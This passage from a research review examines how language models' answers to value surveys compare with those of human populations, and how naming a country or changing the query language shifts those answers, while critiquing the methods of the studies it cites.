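In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, 93.5% of all replies were valid, but only 76% of GPT-3.5's were. Some valid replies were still meaningless. When asked how important leisure was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI does not need leisure. The analysis therefore covers only prompts that asked the model to answer as a human or as a person from a named country. These answers are easier to interpret, but the "human" prompt does not quite test the model's default answers.

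### Answers that match one at a time

All the measures so far treat questions separately or combine them into a few numbers, but people's opinions on different questions are correlated. Someone who thinks religion should play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match the share of people who hold each view but combine the views in ways that few people do.

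To test for this, Libovický treated each run of the survey as one respondent and calculated the correlation between the answers to each pair of questions. He then measured how far these correlations were from those among real respondents. Human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, and models differed from human populations by 1.1 to 2.1. The setup in which Mistral 7B came closest to American averages scored 1.62, because its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's are. The method may explain some of this, since each run put all 143 questions in one conversation and the model could build on its earlier answers.

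*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer like a demographic group. Training the model on posts from the group's online forums better reproduced the group's answers to single questions, while describing the group in the prompt reproduced the correlations between questions slightly better. Neither method came close to the human pattern. This is a serious problem for replacing survey respondents with a model. It matters less for studying a model's default values, because a model can lean toward a country's typical answers without reproducing the variety among that country's people.

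A more basic objection is that survey answers may not reflect values at all. Questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models in which those that agreed more with one set of statements also agreed more with the opposite set. Much of what looks like a value may therefore be a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Questionnaires with equal numbers of statements in each direction can reveal this tendency, whereas one-sided questionnaires would record it as a consistent attitude.

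### Translations and countries

Even official translations of a survey question can differ in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that a WVS question about casual sex refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. Comparing a model's Arabic answers with those of Egyptians is still fair, since both respond to the same wording. But if the model answers differently in Arabic and German, the translation may be the cause. Having first-language speakers correct translations catches mistakes, but the researchers deliberately kept the official wording.

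Social scientists also disagree about whether the human scores are comparable. According to Didenko and colleagues, one analysis found that only the part of a WVS index dealing with sexual and reproductive choice worked the same way across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, and several others think requiring such equivalence is too strict.

Using countries to stand in for cultures can also distort the results, especially when a study pairs each language with only one country. If a model becomes more accepting of divorce when asked in English, a study that compares it only with the United States could record a move away from English speakers' values, even though the model had moved closer to British values. Comparing the model's answers with those from several countries that share a language would reveal this.

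### What makes a study trustworthy

Few studies deal with all of these problems, but a reader can look for these features:

- **Choices made in advance.** Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their questions, prompts and measures before running the test, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.
- **Variation in the prompts as well as repeated runs.** A hundred runs of one prompt give a precise answer to that prompt only. The study should also vary the wording and option order, and report the spread of the answers.
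- **Something to compare the score with.** Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, include random guessing and the same prompts without a description of the respondent. Differences between real countries are equally useful.
- **Results for each question.** These should include refusals and neutral answers, because an overall score can depend on a few items.
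- **Translations that first-language speakers have checked.** The study should publish them so that others can look for changes of meaning.
- **A claim no wider than the test.** Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the situations that concern the researcher and limiting the conclusions to those situations. A study of multiple-choice answers in English, for example, can't establish how a model gives marriage advice in Hindi.

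## Whose values do models express when no culture is specified?

When a prompt names no country, most of the models tested give answers closest to those of people in rich Western countries and farthest from those of people in countries such as Jordan, Ethiopia and Pakistan. The closest country varies between studies, however, and a model's answers can differ considerably even from those of the population it most resembles.

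### Early tests

The earliest evidence comes from GPT-3 in 2021, when OpenAI had trained it little beyond pretraining. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues collected outputs from it that year, first described them in a 2022 preprint, and analyze them in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). They chose laws, speeches and philosophical texts whose values conflict with majority opinion in the United States, and had GPT-3 summarize each at least six times.

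One text was an Australian law that treats gun ownership as a privilege, conditional on public safety. One summary of it contained a warning that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns and with them the right to self-defense, and a call for readers to lobby their representatives against the law. Other summaries turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a statement about controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents kept more of the original values.

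These examples show that such shifts happened but not how often, because the researchers selected striking cases and treated even one altered summary in six as meaningful. They also chose only texts that conflict with American values, so almost any distortion could look like a shift toward those values. The firearms summary is stronger evidence of such a shift because it adds arguments from the American gun debate that do not appear in the law.

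Surveys allow a more direct comparison with real populations. Durmus and colleagues put their 2,556 questions to a single Anthropic model from 2023 or earlier. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who rated its answers during post-training were North Americans. Anthropic had also trained it on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers asked the questions in three ways:

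- **Unchanged.** The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The amount of preference training made little difference to this result.
- **With a country named.** When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers moved toward that country's. The researchers tried six countries, including China and Russia.
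- **Translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.** The answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak the language. In Russian, they still resembled American, Canadian and some European answers more than Russian ones.

One question shows the limits of country prompting. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. Asked how a Russian would respond, it gave that option 73.9%. About 31% of respondents in Russia chose it, as did about the same share in the United States. The default answer therefore greatly understated disapproval in both countries, and naming Russia led the model to overstate disapproval among Russians.

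The last two methods could also produce opposite answers. In Turkey, 57% of respondents thought the government should be able to prevent public calls for violent protest. The model agreed when asked in English how a Turkish person would respond, but defended free speech when asked the question in Turkish.

For *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI GPT model each question in the seventh World Values Survey 1,000 times. They compared its answers on 262 items with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, New Zealand, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

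Atari and colleagues then measured how strongly GPT's answers correlated with each country's average answers. The resemblance fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with distance data. They describe GPT's answers as WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The resemblance also had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A country's wealth and development therefore seem to predict the resemblance at least as well as its cultural closeness to the United States.

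### Five versions of GPT on one map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map alongside 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They asked each model the ten survey questions the map is based on, in English, with up to ten wordings of the prompt. The table shows distances on the map for the four newer models, first without a country in the prompt and then with instructions to answer as a person from each country.

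| Model | Two of the nearest countries | Farthest country | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
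| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

By default, all five OpenAI models leaned toward "Western" self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and gay people. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, which covers religion, authority and family. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

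The prompts without a country included an instruction to answer as an "average human being", or a similar phrase, so they do not quite test the model's default answers. The results are a badly skewed picture of a typical person, since few populations are as secular and tolerant as Swedes or Finns.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country helped most where its default answers were furthest from those of real people there. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan and from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. The close default match with Finland was therefore probably not an imitation of Finns in particular.

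OpenAI released all five models between 2020 and May 2024, so they are several generations older than its current ones.

### Newer models and groups within Europe

A country's average hides large differences among its people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined whether newer models match some groups better than others. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and V4, Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two reasoning settings. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

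The researchers asked the models 47 questions in English, 20 times each, without telling them to answer as a particular kind of person. They then compared each model's most frequent answer with each respondent's. To score a question, they divided the gap between the two answers by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. A respondent's overall score is the average across questions.

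Averaged over the models, Swedes had the highest scores and Bulgarians the lowest. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored above Balkan and Baltic ones. Across the whole sample, scores were higher for people with more education, higher incomes and a stronger interest in politics, and lower for more religious people.

| Groups compared | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
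| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

These differences are consistent but small. On a question with five options, 0.09 is slightly less than half a step.

On average, the youngest and oldest groups matched the models less closely than the middle age groups, and the pattern by age differed from model to model. People living on farms or in the countryside matched the models more closely than those in big cities. People who spent the most time online scored above average, but so did those who spent the least. These results don't support the expectation that young, urban people who spend much of their time online would match the models best.

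*Implicit bias in digital health* reports a similar pattern for attitudes to health. Models reproduced the attitudes of better-educated and richer people more accurately, and also those of internet users.

When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries' scores hardly changed. This suggests that Swedes don't score higher than Bulgarians simply because more of them belong to the groups that match well. Depending on the model, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores. Country and social characteristics together explained 28% to 43%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained.

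A model can score high without sharing people's opinions if it tends to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest overall scores, both did this. The researchers left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions, so the results may miss some of the subjects on which models and people differ most.

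### What "Western" covers

The countries closest to the models in values come from more than one cultural group, and most are better described as rich, secular and tolerant than as Western. They include Uruguay in Atari and colleagues' study and Andorra in Tao and colleagues' study, while *LLMs and Cultural Values* puts Japan alongside the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Bulgaria, an EU member, is the farthest from the models in the European study.

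"American" is an even less reliable description. It fits the firearms summary, and the United States was one of the two closest countries in Atari and colleagues' study. But Tao and colleagues do not list it among the three nearest countries for any of the four GPT models in the table above. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Tao and colleagues used ten items that separate secular and tolerant societies from the rest, and northern Europe is near one end of the range on these items.

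A model in that position may not closely resemble even its nearest country. If a model gave the most tolerant answer to every question, its nearest country would be the most tolerant one in the survey, even if hardly anyone there answered that way. Atari and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch. GPT was closest to people in WEIRD countries, but it was an outlier compared with every population on two of the first four principal components of the survey answers.

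The skew also depends on the topic, and is most consistent on tolerance and equality. In the European study, most models either refused to answer questions about gender equality and same-sex couples or answered in favor of equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest this may explain why religious people matched the models less well. If so, a few topics could account for much of the apparent distance between models and religious people, even if the two agree on other topics.

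Models also seem to favor individual choice more in private life than at work. In the scenarios of Didenko and colleagues, the 20 models chose the secular or "emancipative" option ("emancipative" means valuing autonomy and equality over obedience) 76% of the time when the subject was family and 58% when it was work. They also chose it more often when judging someone else's behavior (80%) than when acting as an agent (57%). The scenarios differ in more than topic and role, so these gaps may partly reflect how attractive the particular options were.

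*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a similar contrast in personal advice. The study gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two other language models rated how individualist the 840 replies were. The advice strongly favored the individual's own wishes on arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage, but the models tended to recommend caution when users asked whether to challenge a manager. Most prompts named the user's country or were in a language other than English, so the study only partly tests default values.

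Jeripity Venkata also reports that the advice was more individualist than local opinion by 0.76 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a reversed one in Japan. These figures are doubtful. The paper says that question 45 of the World Values Survey is about divorce and question 75 is about gender roles, but in the seventh wave's questionnaire they are about respect for authority and confidence in universities. If the analysis used the questions with those numbers, it compared advice about marriage with opinions on other topics.

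### Do models from Chinese developers differ?

Nearly all the early evidence came from American models. If a model's default values reflect where its developer is based, or the text the developer trains it on, Chinese models should give different answers from American ones.

Some comparisons have found that Western and Chinese models express different values. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, a four-page workshop paper, report that Western models prioritized values such as "Autonomy" and Chinese models values such as "Harmony". They attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, also found distinct cultural perspectives when they compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large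 Language Models* (2025) gave DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini a questionnaire on basic human values. It reports a difference on values such as power and achievement, which it interprets as a contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures.

Other studies find little or no division by nationality. In the European study, the models, including the two from DeepSeek, tended to match the same groups well. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found much the same response patterns in all ten of its models, wherever their developers were based. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate Chinese political texts, cites an evaluation in which models clustered more by their developers' alignment strategy than by nationality.

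Didenko and colleagues' scenarios allow a rough comparison of individual models. The table shows how often each model chose the second of the two options, which was usually the secular or emancipative one.

| Model | Developer's country | Second option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 84% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 66% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 64% |
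| GPT-5 | United States | 58% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 57% |

The two Chinese models fall between American ones, so the figures show no simple split between the two countries' models. However, a tendency to choose the second option regardless of its content could affect these figures.

The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the studies measure different things. Two models could both be closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians while one places more weight on harmony than the other. The European study also had no Chinese respondents and used only English prompts, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's models are closer than American ones to public opinion in China.

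Comparing one or two models from each country can also confuse differences between companies with differences between countries. In the scenario data, the two American models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are 26 percentage points apart, a wider gap than between either of them and either Chinese model. So a contrast between ChatGPT and ErnieBot could come from the two companies' choices and have little to do with their countries.

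## Do a model's answers to value questions change with the language of the query?

Most tests of a model's default values use English questions, so they can't show what it tells someone who writes in Arabic or Hindi. Its answers usually change when the question is in another language, but there is much weaker evidence that they move toward the values of the people who speak that language. Some studies find a modest shift in that direction. Even then, models asked in Arabic tend to answer more like Americans than like Egyptians.

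To detect a change, researchers need only compare a model's answers to the same questions in two languages. To show that asking in Hindi moves the answers closer to those Indians give, they also need Indian survey data, and they should check that Hindi doesn't move the answers toward everyone else's by the same amount.

### From fill-in-the-blank tests to chatbots

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which were trained to fill gaps in text and had not been turned into assistants. The team therefore rewrote questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey as statements with a missing word. For example, the model had to complete "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is" with "important" or "unimportant". They chose 13 languages, each spoken by most people in one country and few people elsewhere. According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the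 answers differed significantly between languages, but not in the way that survey answers differ between countries. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) repeated the test with mT5 and again found considerable differences between languages and only minor correlations with people's answers.

XLM-R and the other models had not gone through preference training, so post-training can't be the only reason that answers fail to match a language's speakers. The method was crude, though, since a model may prefer one word in a gap because that word is more common in the language.

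Hämmerl and others (2023) studied moral judgments in multilingual models of the same period. Their main finding is the paper's title, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) cites the paper among studies in which models agreed inconsistently with human moral judgments outside English and other well-represented languages.

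Early tests of chatbots gave similar results. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found that a model expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could express different ones in English and Chinese. Values also differed more among Llama 2 models of different sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) than between Llama 2 and Mixtral, a model from another company. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also summarizes the work of Kharchenko and others (2024), who asked five chatbots for advice in about three dozen languages. The advice varied, but it followed the differences between countries to a significant degree only for GPT-4o, on individualism, in high-resource languages.

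### Ten models in eleven languages

The most detailed test is *LLMs and Cultural Values* itself, which appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. It covers ten models from American, French and Chinese developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers paired each of 11 languages with one country and put 63 survey questions to the models in four versions:

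1. In the country's language, with no perspective specified.
2. In the country's language, with the instruction to "reply from the perspective of a human".
3. In the country's language, with the instruction to reply as a person from that country.
4. In English, with the instruction to reply as a person from that country.

The four versions produced 332,640 responses. The main analysis leaves out version 1, whose answers mixed human and machine perspectives, so version 2 is the test of language alone.

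Changing the language of the query altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did. The researchers measured variation by dividing the standard deviation of the average answers across the 11 countries by their mean. On the WVS questions, this ratio was 0.21 for people, 0.16 for models when only the language changed, and 0.18 for models answering in English as people from each country. Language made little difference on some topics, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. There the ratio was 0.59 for people but only 0.10 for models when the language changed, because the models rated homosexuality highly justifiable almost regardless of language.

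The researchers then tested whether asking in a country's language moved the models' answers toward those of people in that country. They correlated the models' answers to 23 WVS questions with each country's average answers. The table shows the results, averaged over the ten models. The last column compares the models' local-language answers with Americans' answers.

| Country | English | Local language | English, country named | Local language, country named | Local language, compared with Americans |
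|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
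| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Switching from English to the local language raised the correlation between the models' answers and local opinion in eight of the ten countries. The increase was largest in India, Turkey and Egypt, where the English answers were almost uncorrelated with local opinion. The language of a question therefore adds some information about its speakers, but not enough to overcome the models' defaults. The answers to Hindi questions had a correlation of 0.25 with those of Indians and 0.70 with those of Americans.

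A model's answers can change with the query language without becoming more like those of the language's speakers. For example, asking in Russian gave a worse match with Russians' answers than asking in English, and asking in Hindi gave a better match (0.41) than either.

In all three versions, the models' answers were closest on average to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan is in this group because Japanese respondents answered these questions much like people in the other three countries. Official support for other languages did not eliminate this tendency. The version of Llama in the study officially supports Hindi and Portuguese but not Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers matched those of people in the Netherlands and Japan much better than those of people in India and Brazil.

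Compared with prompts aimed at other countries, naming the target country in an English prompt raised the correlation with that country by 0.16, about twice the 0.08 gained from using its language alone. Doing both also raised it by 0.16 on average, but the results varied by country. Adding the local language increased the benefit of naming the country for China and India and reduced it for Germany and Russia.

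Prompting in the local language did less well in a second analysis, which tested, for each question, whether the models gave higher answers for the countries where people gave higher answers. On the WVS questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with language alone, 0.44 with the country named in English, and 0.38 with both. On Hofstede's six dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.53 and 0.28. In both cases, adding the local language to the country's name lowered the correlation. The researchers conclude that the variation due to language is largely unrelated to the differences between populations and can obscure the information that the country's name provides.

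The results vary greatly by topic and model. With language alone, the correlation was 0.62 for the question about casual sex and 0.55 for the importance of religion, but negative for the importance of politics and the benefits of science. On Hofstede's individualism dimension, it was 0.79 for GPT-4o and −0.31 for Mistral Large. An average across models can therefore be a poor guide to any one model.

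Naming a country in the prompt also causes problems, such as stereotyping. When a prompt asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. When answering as a Russian, Llama sometimes began with "Comrade". When the English prompt asked for an Arab perspective, the models' answers were closer to those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than to those of Egyptians (0.48), the only Arab population in the comparison.

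### Predicting how people will answer

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about language. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions in English and eight other languages. In each of the ten countries they compared, the WVS had interviewed everyone in a single language.

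Instead of choosing an answer, the models wrote down a percentage for each option. The researchers compared these percentages with the survey results using this score:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − W / (N − 1))

N is the number of answer options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, it takes into account how far apart the options are on the scale. A perfect match scores 1.

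The table gives the average over the eight models for seven of the countries.

| Country | English | Local language | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
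| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

Using the local language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more than either alone. The researchers also gave the models five real answer distributions from the target country. Across all three setups, the models scored better in the local language than in English in over 82% of the 240 comparisons.

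The improvements are consistent but small. On a question with four options, a 0.02 rise in the score means the average distance from the population's answers shrinks by 0.06 of a step. GPT-5 benefited less reliably than the average suggests. When the prompt named no country, switching to the local language slightly lowered its score for Germany, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay.

Spanish helped less than most other languages. Liu and colleagues suggest that a question in Spanish moves a model's answers toward the average opinion of Spanish speakers, which may not fit any one country. The language alone does not distinguish a Uruguayan user from a Mexican one.

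Small models sometimes did worse in the local language. For China, switching from English to Chinese lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but raised those of all the larger ones, from 3 to 72 billion. In German, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also did worse, and only those with 3 and 72 billion improved. A model may need some ability in a language before using that language helps, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

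The models were told to answer "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", which limits what these results can show about a model's own values. A model could treat the Chinese version as a request to predict Chinese survey answers, and predict them well, without any change in the opinions it would express itself. The study is therefore better evidence of what models know about people's values than of the values they express by default.

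Liu and colleagues also compared each country's own language only with English. If a model gives more moderate percentages in any language other than English, its answers could move closer to the opinions of many populations. Comparing the model's answers in Chinese with German opinion, for example, would help rule this out.

### Personal advice and the user's country

Someone who asks for advice in Hindi may or may not mention being from India. In the audit of personal advice from April 2026, Jeripity Venkata separated these two clues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same ten dilemmas under four conditions:

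1. In English, with no country stated.
2. In the local language, with no country stated.
3. In the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India".
4. In English, with the same sentence.

The two language models rated the replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averages their ratings. Conditions 3 and 4 differ only in language, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of its effect. The other comparisons use condition 1, which has only ten replies per model, as a baseline. The table reports those effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

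| Model | Effect of language with the country stated (points) | p-value | Effect of language with no country stated (d) | Effect of stating the country in English (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.144 | 0.017 | −0.39 | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.094 | 0.097 | −0.32 | −0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.139 | 0.034 | −0.75 | −1.21 |

With the country held constant, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the user's language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 follows the stated country regardless of language. That conclusion is too strong. GPT-5.4's estimated language effect is two-thirds the size of Gemini's and in the same direction, so the model may also respond to language.

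The effects for the other two models are also uncertain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if language had no effect, and running three tests increases the chance of a false positive. A common correction for this would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Gemini's p-value is above that threshold, and Claude's is about equal to it. Both effects are also small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of one rater's scores.

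Stating the user's country moved all three models toward more collectivist advice, and had a larger effect than changing the language. Part of this effect could come from the raters, because their instructions named the user's country. The raters may also have scored a reply in Hindi differently from an equivalent one in English, though that alone would not explain why Claude and Gemini moved in opposite directions when the language changed. Automatic translation of the dilemmas adds another source of error.

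More collectivist advice isn't necessarily closer to the values of the people who speak the language. The average combines India with Germany and Japan, where local opinion may lean quite differently. The audit's comparison with the World Values Survey can't show whether either model moved toward local values, because it seems to use the wrong survey questions.

### Civic and moral judgments

Vicario and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, in many more languages. They asked it to rate how justifiable 13 acts are on a scale from 1 to 10, in every language in which the WVS or the related European Values Study had interviewed people. They asked each question ten times per language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the survey interviews. Nigeria's score, for example, is weighted 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

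The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers often belonged to different families. The answers agreed most with public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also understated how much public opinion differs between Western and non-Western countries. Much of this understatement came from questions about sexuality, divorce and the end of life.

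| Acts | Model's answers compared with public opinion |
|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, taking bribes, avoiding fares, claiming benefits falsely | Stricter almost everywhere, with little difference between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered in the range typical of Western countries |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than people in non-Western countries; mixed results in Western ones |
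| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with larger differences between countries than among people |

The paper is inconsistent about the second group. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-Western countries. But people in Western countries accept these acts more readily, so a model whose answers cluster around Western levels of acceptance should be more permissive than most other populations.

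Political violence is the clearest case of the model's answers changing with the language without matching the views of that language's speakers. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, yet the model's acceptance of it varied by language. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets the term, including how serious it takes the violence to be. If so, some of the differences may reflect different readings of the question rather than different moral judgments.

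Using language to represent a country also limits how closely the model's answers can match the views of people there. Spaniards are much more accepting of divorce than Mexicans, but the model gives almost the same answers for both countries because it receives nearly all their questions in Spanish.

According to MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, Mohammad Atari, who led *Which Humans?*, said that his team had repeated the study with newer models and added Spanish translations, and that the results were, in MacAndrew's words, "largely unchanged". The article gives no figures and does not name the models, so the size of any change is unknown. Spanish is also a weak test of whether language moves a model away from Western values, because Spain is a Western country and Uruguay was one of the two closest matches in the original study, which used English.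 A similar result in Arabic or Urdu would be more informative.

### Political questions in English and Chinese

The effect of language is easier to see on political disputes. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested American and Chinese models with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. The prompts asked for texts on 60 political issues taken from national news outlets in the two countries, which is closer to ordinary use than a survey question. Both the prompt's language and the model's country of origin affected the political slant of the texts. Language had the larger effect on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the model's origin better predicted the slant on American governance and foreign policy.

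*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired each statement about US-China tensions with a version that reversed the roles, so that a tendency to agree with everything would cancel out. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more toward China's side in Mandarin than in English. The query language, the developer's country and the topic had roughly equal, additive effects.

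*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Some Chinese models refused to answer or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position. Several Western models also did worse in Chinese by the benchmark's standards. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and so has a stake in the dispute, but the other two studies also found that the language of the query affects the answers.

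A pro-China answer can differ from the typical answer of Chinese speakers. Chinese text may overrepresent official positions and underrepresent opinions that people can't safely publish. Chinese speakers in Taiwan may also hold very different views on sovereignty from those on the mainland. If a model becomes more favorable to Beijing when a Taiwanese user asks in Chinese, its answers may be further from what other people in Taiwan believe.

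### Why the results conflict

*LLMs and Cultural Values* and Liu and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Five countries appear in both studies. In China, Japan and Brazil, both found a better match in the local language than in English, though the first study found almost no difference in Brazil. In those three countries, both also found that combining the local language with the country's name improved the match further. They disagree about Germany and Russia, where the local language on its own reduced the match in the first study and improved it in the second.

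The choice of languages doesn't explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues did not test Arabic, Hindi, Persian or Turkish, but this shouldn't have favored their result, because those languages produced some of the largest improvements in the ten-model study.

The difference in method is a more likely reason. If switching to Russian lowers all of a model's ratings by one point, bringing them closer to Russians' ratings, its Wasserstein score improves but the correlations used in *LLMs and Cultural Values* stay the same. The models also had different tasks, predicting the spread of answers in a population in one study and choosing their own answers in the other.

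These differences may also help explain why Durmus and colleagues found that prompting a model in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. Their test was harder to pass, because a model's answers can move toward Russians' when it is prompted in Russian and still be closer to Americans', as they often were in the ten-model study. Durmus and colleagues also tested a single, older model and used token probabilities instead of written percentages.

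A poor translation adds changes to a model's answers that have nothing to do with culture. Using a survey's official translation can also bring the model's answers closer to the respondents' even if the model has learned nothing about local values, because wording that makes an act sound more serious may lead both the model and the respondents to judge it more harshly.

The effect of the query language probably also depends on the subject of the question. It was large for questions about disputes involving China, where Chinese and English texts often support opposing sides. It was small for questions about whether homosexuality or tax fraud is justifiable, possibly because post-training encourages the same answer in every language. None of these studies tested that explanation by comparing models before and after post-training.

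## What happens inside a model when the language of the query changes?

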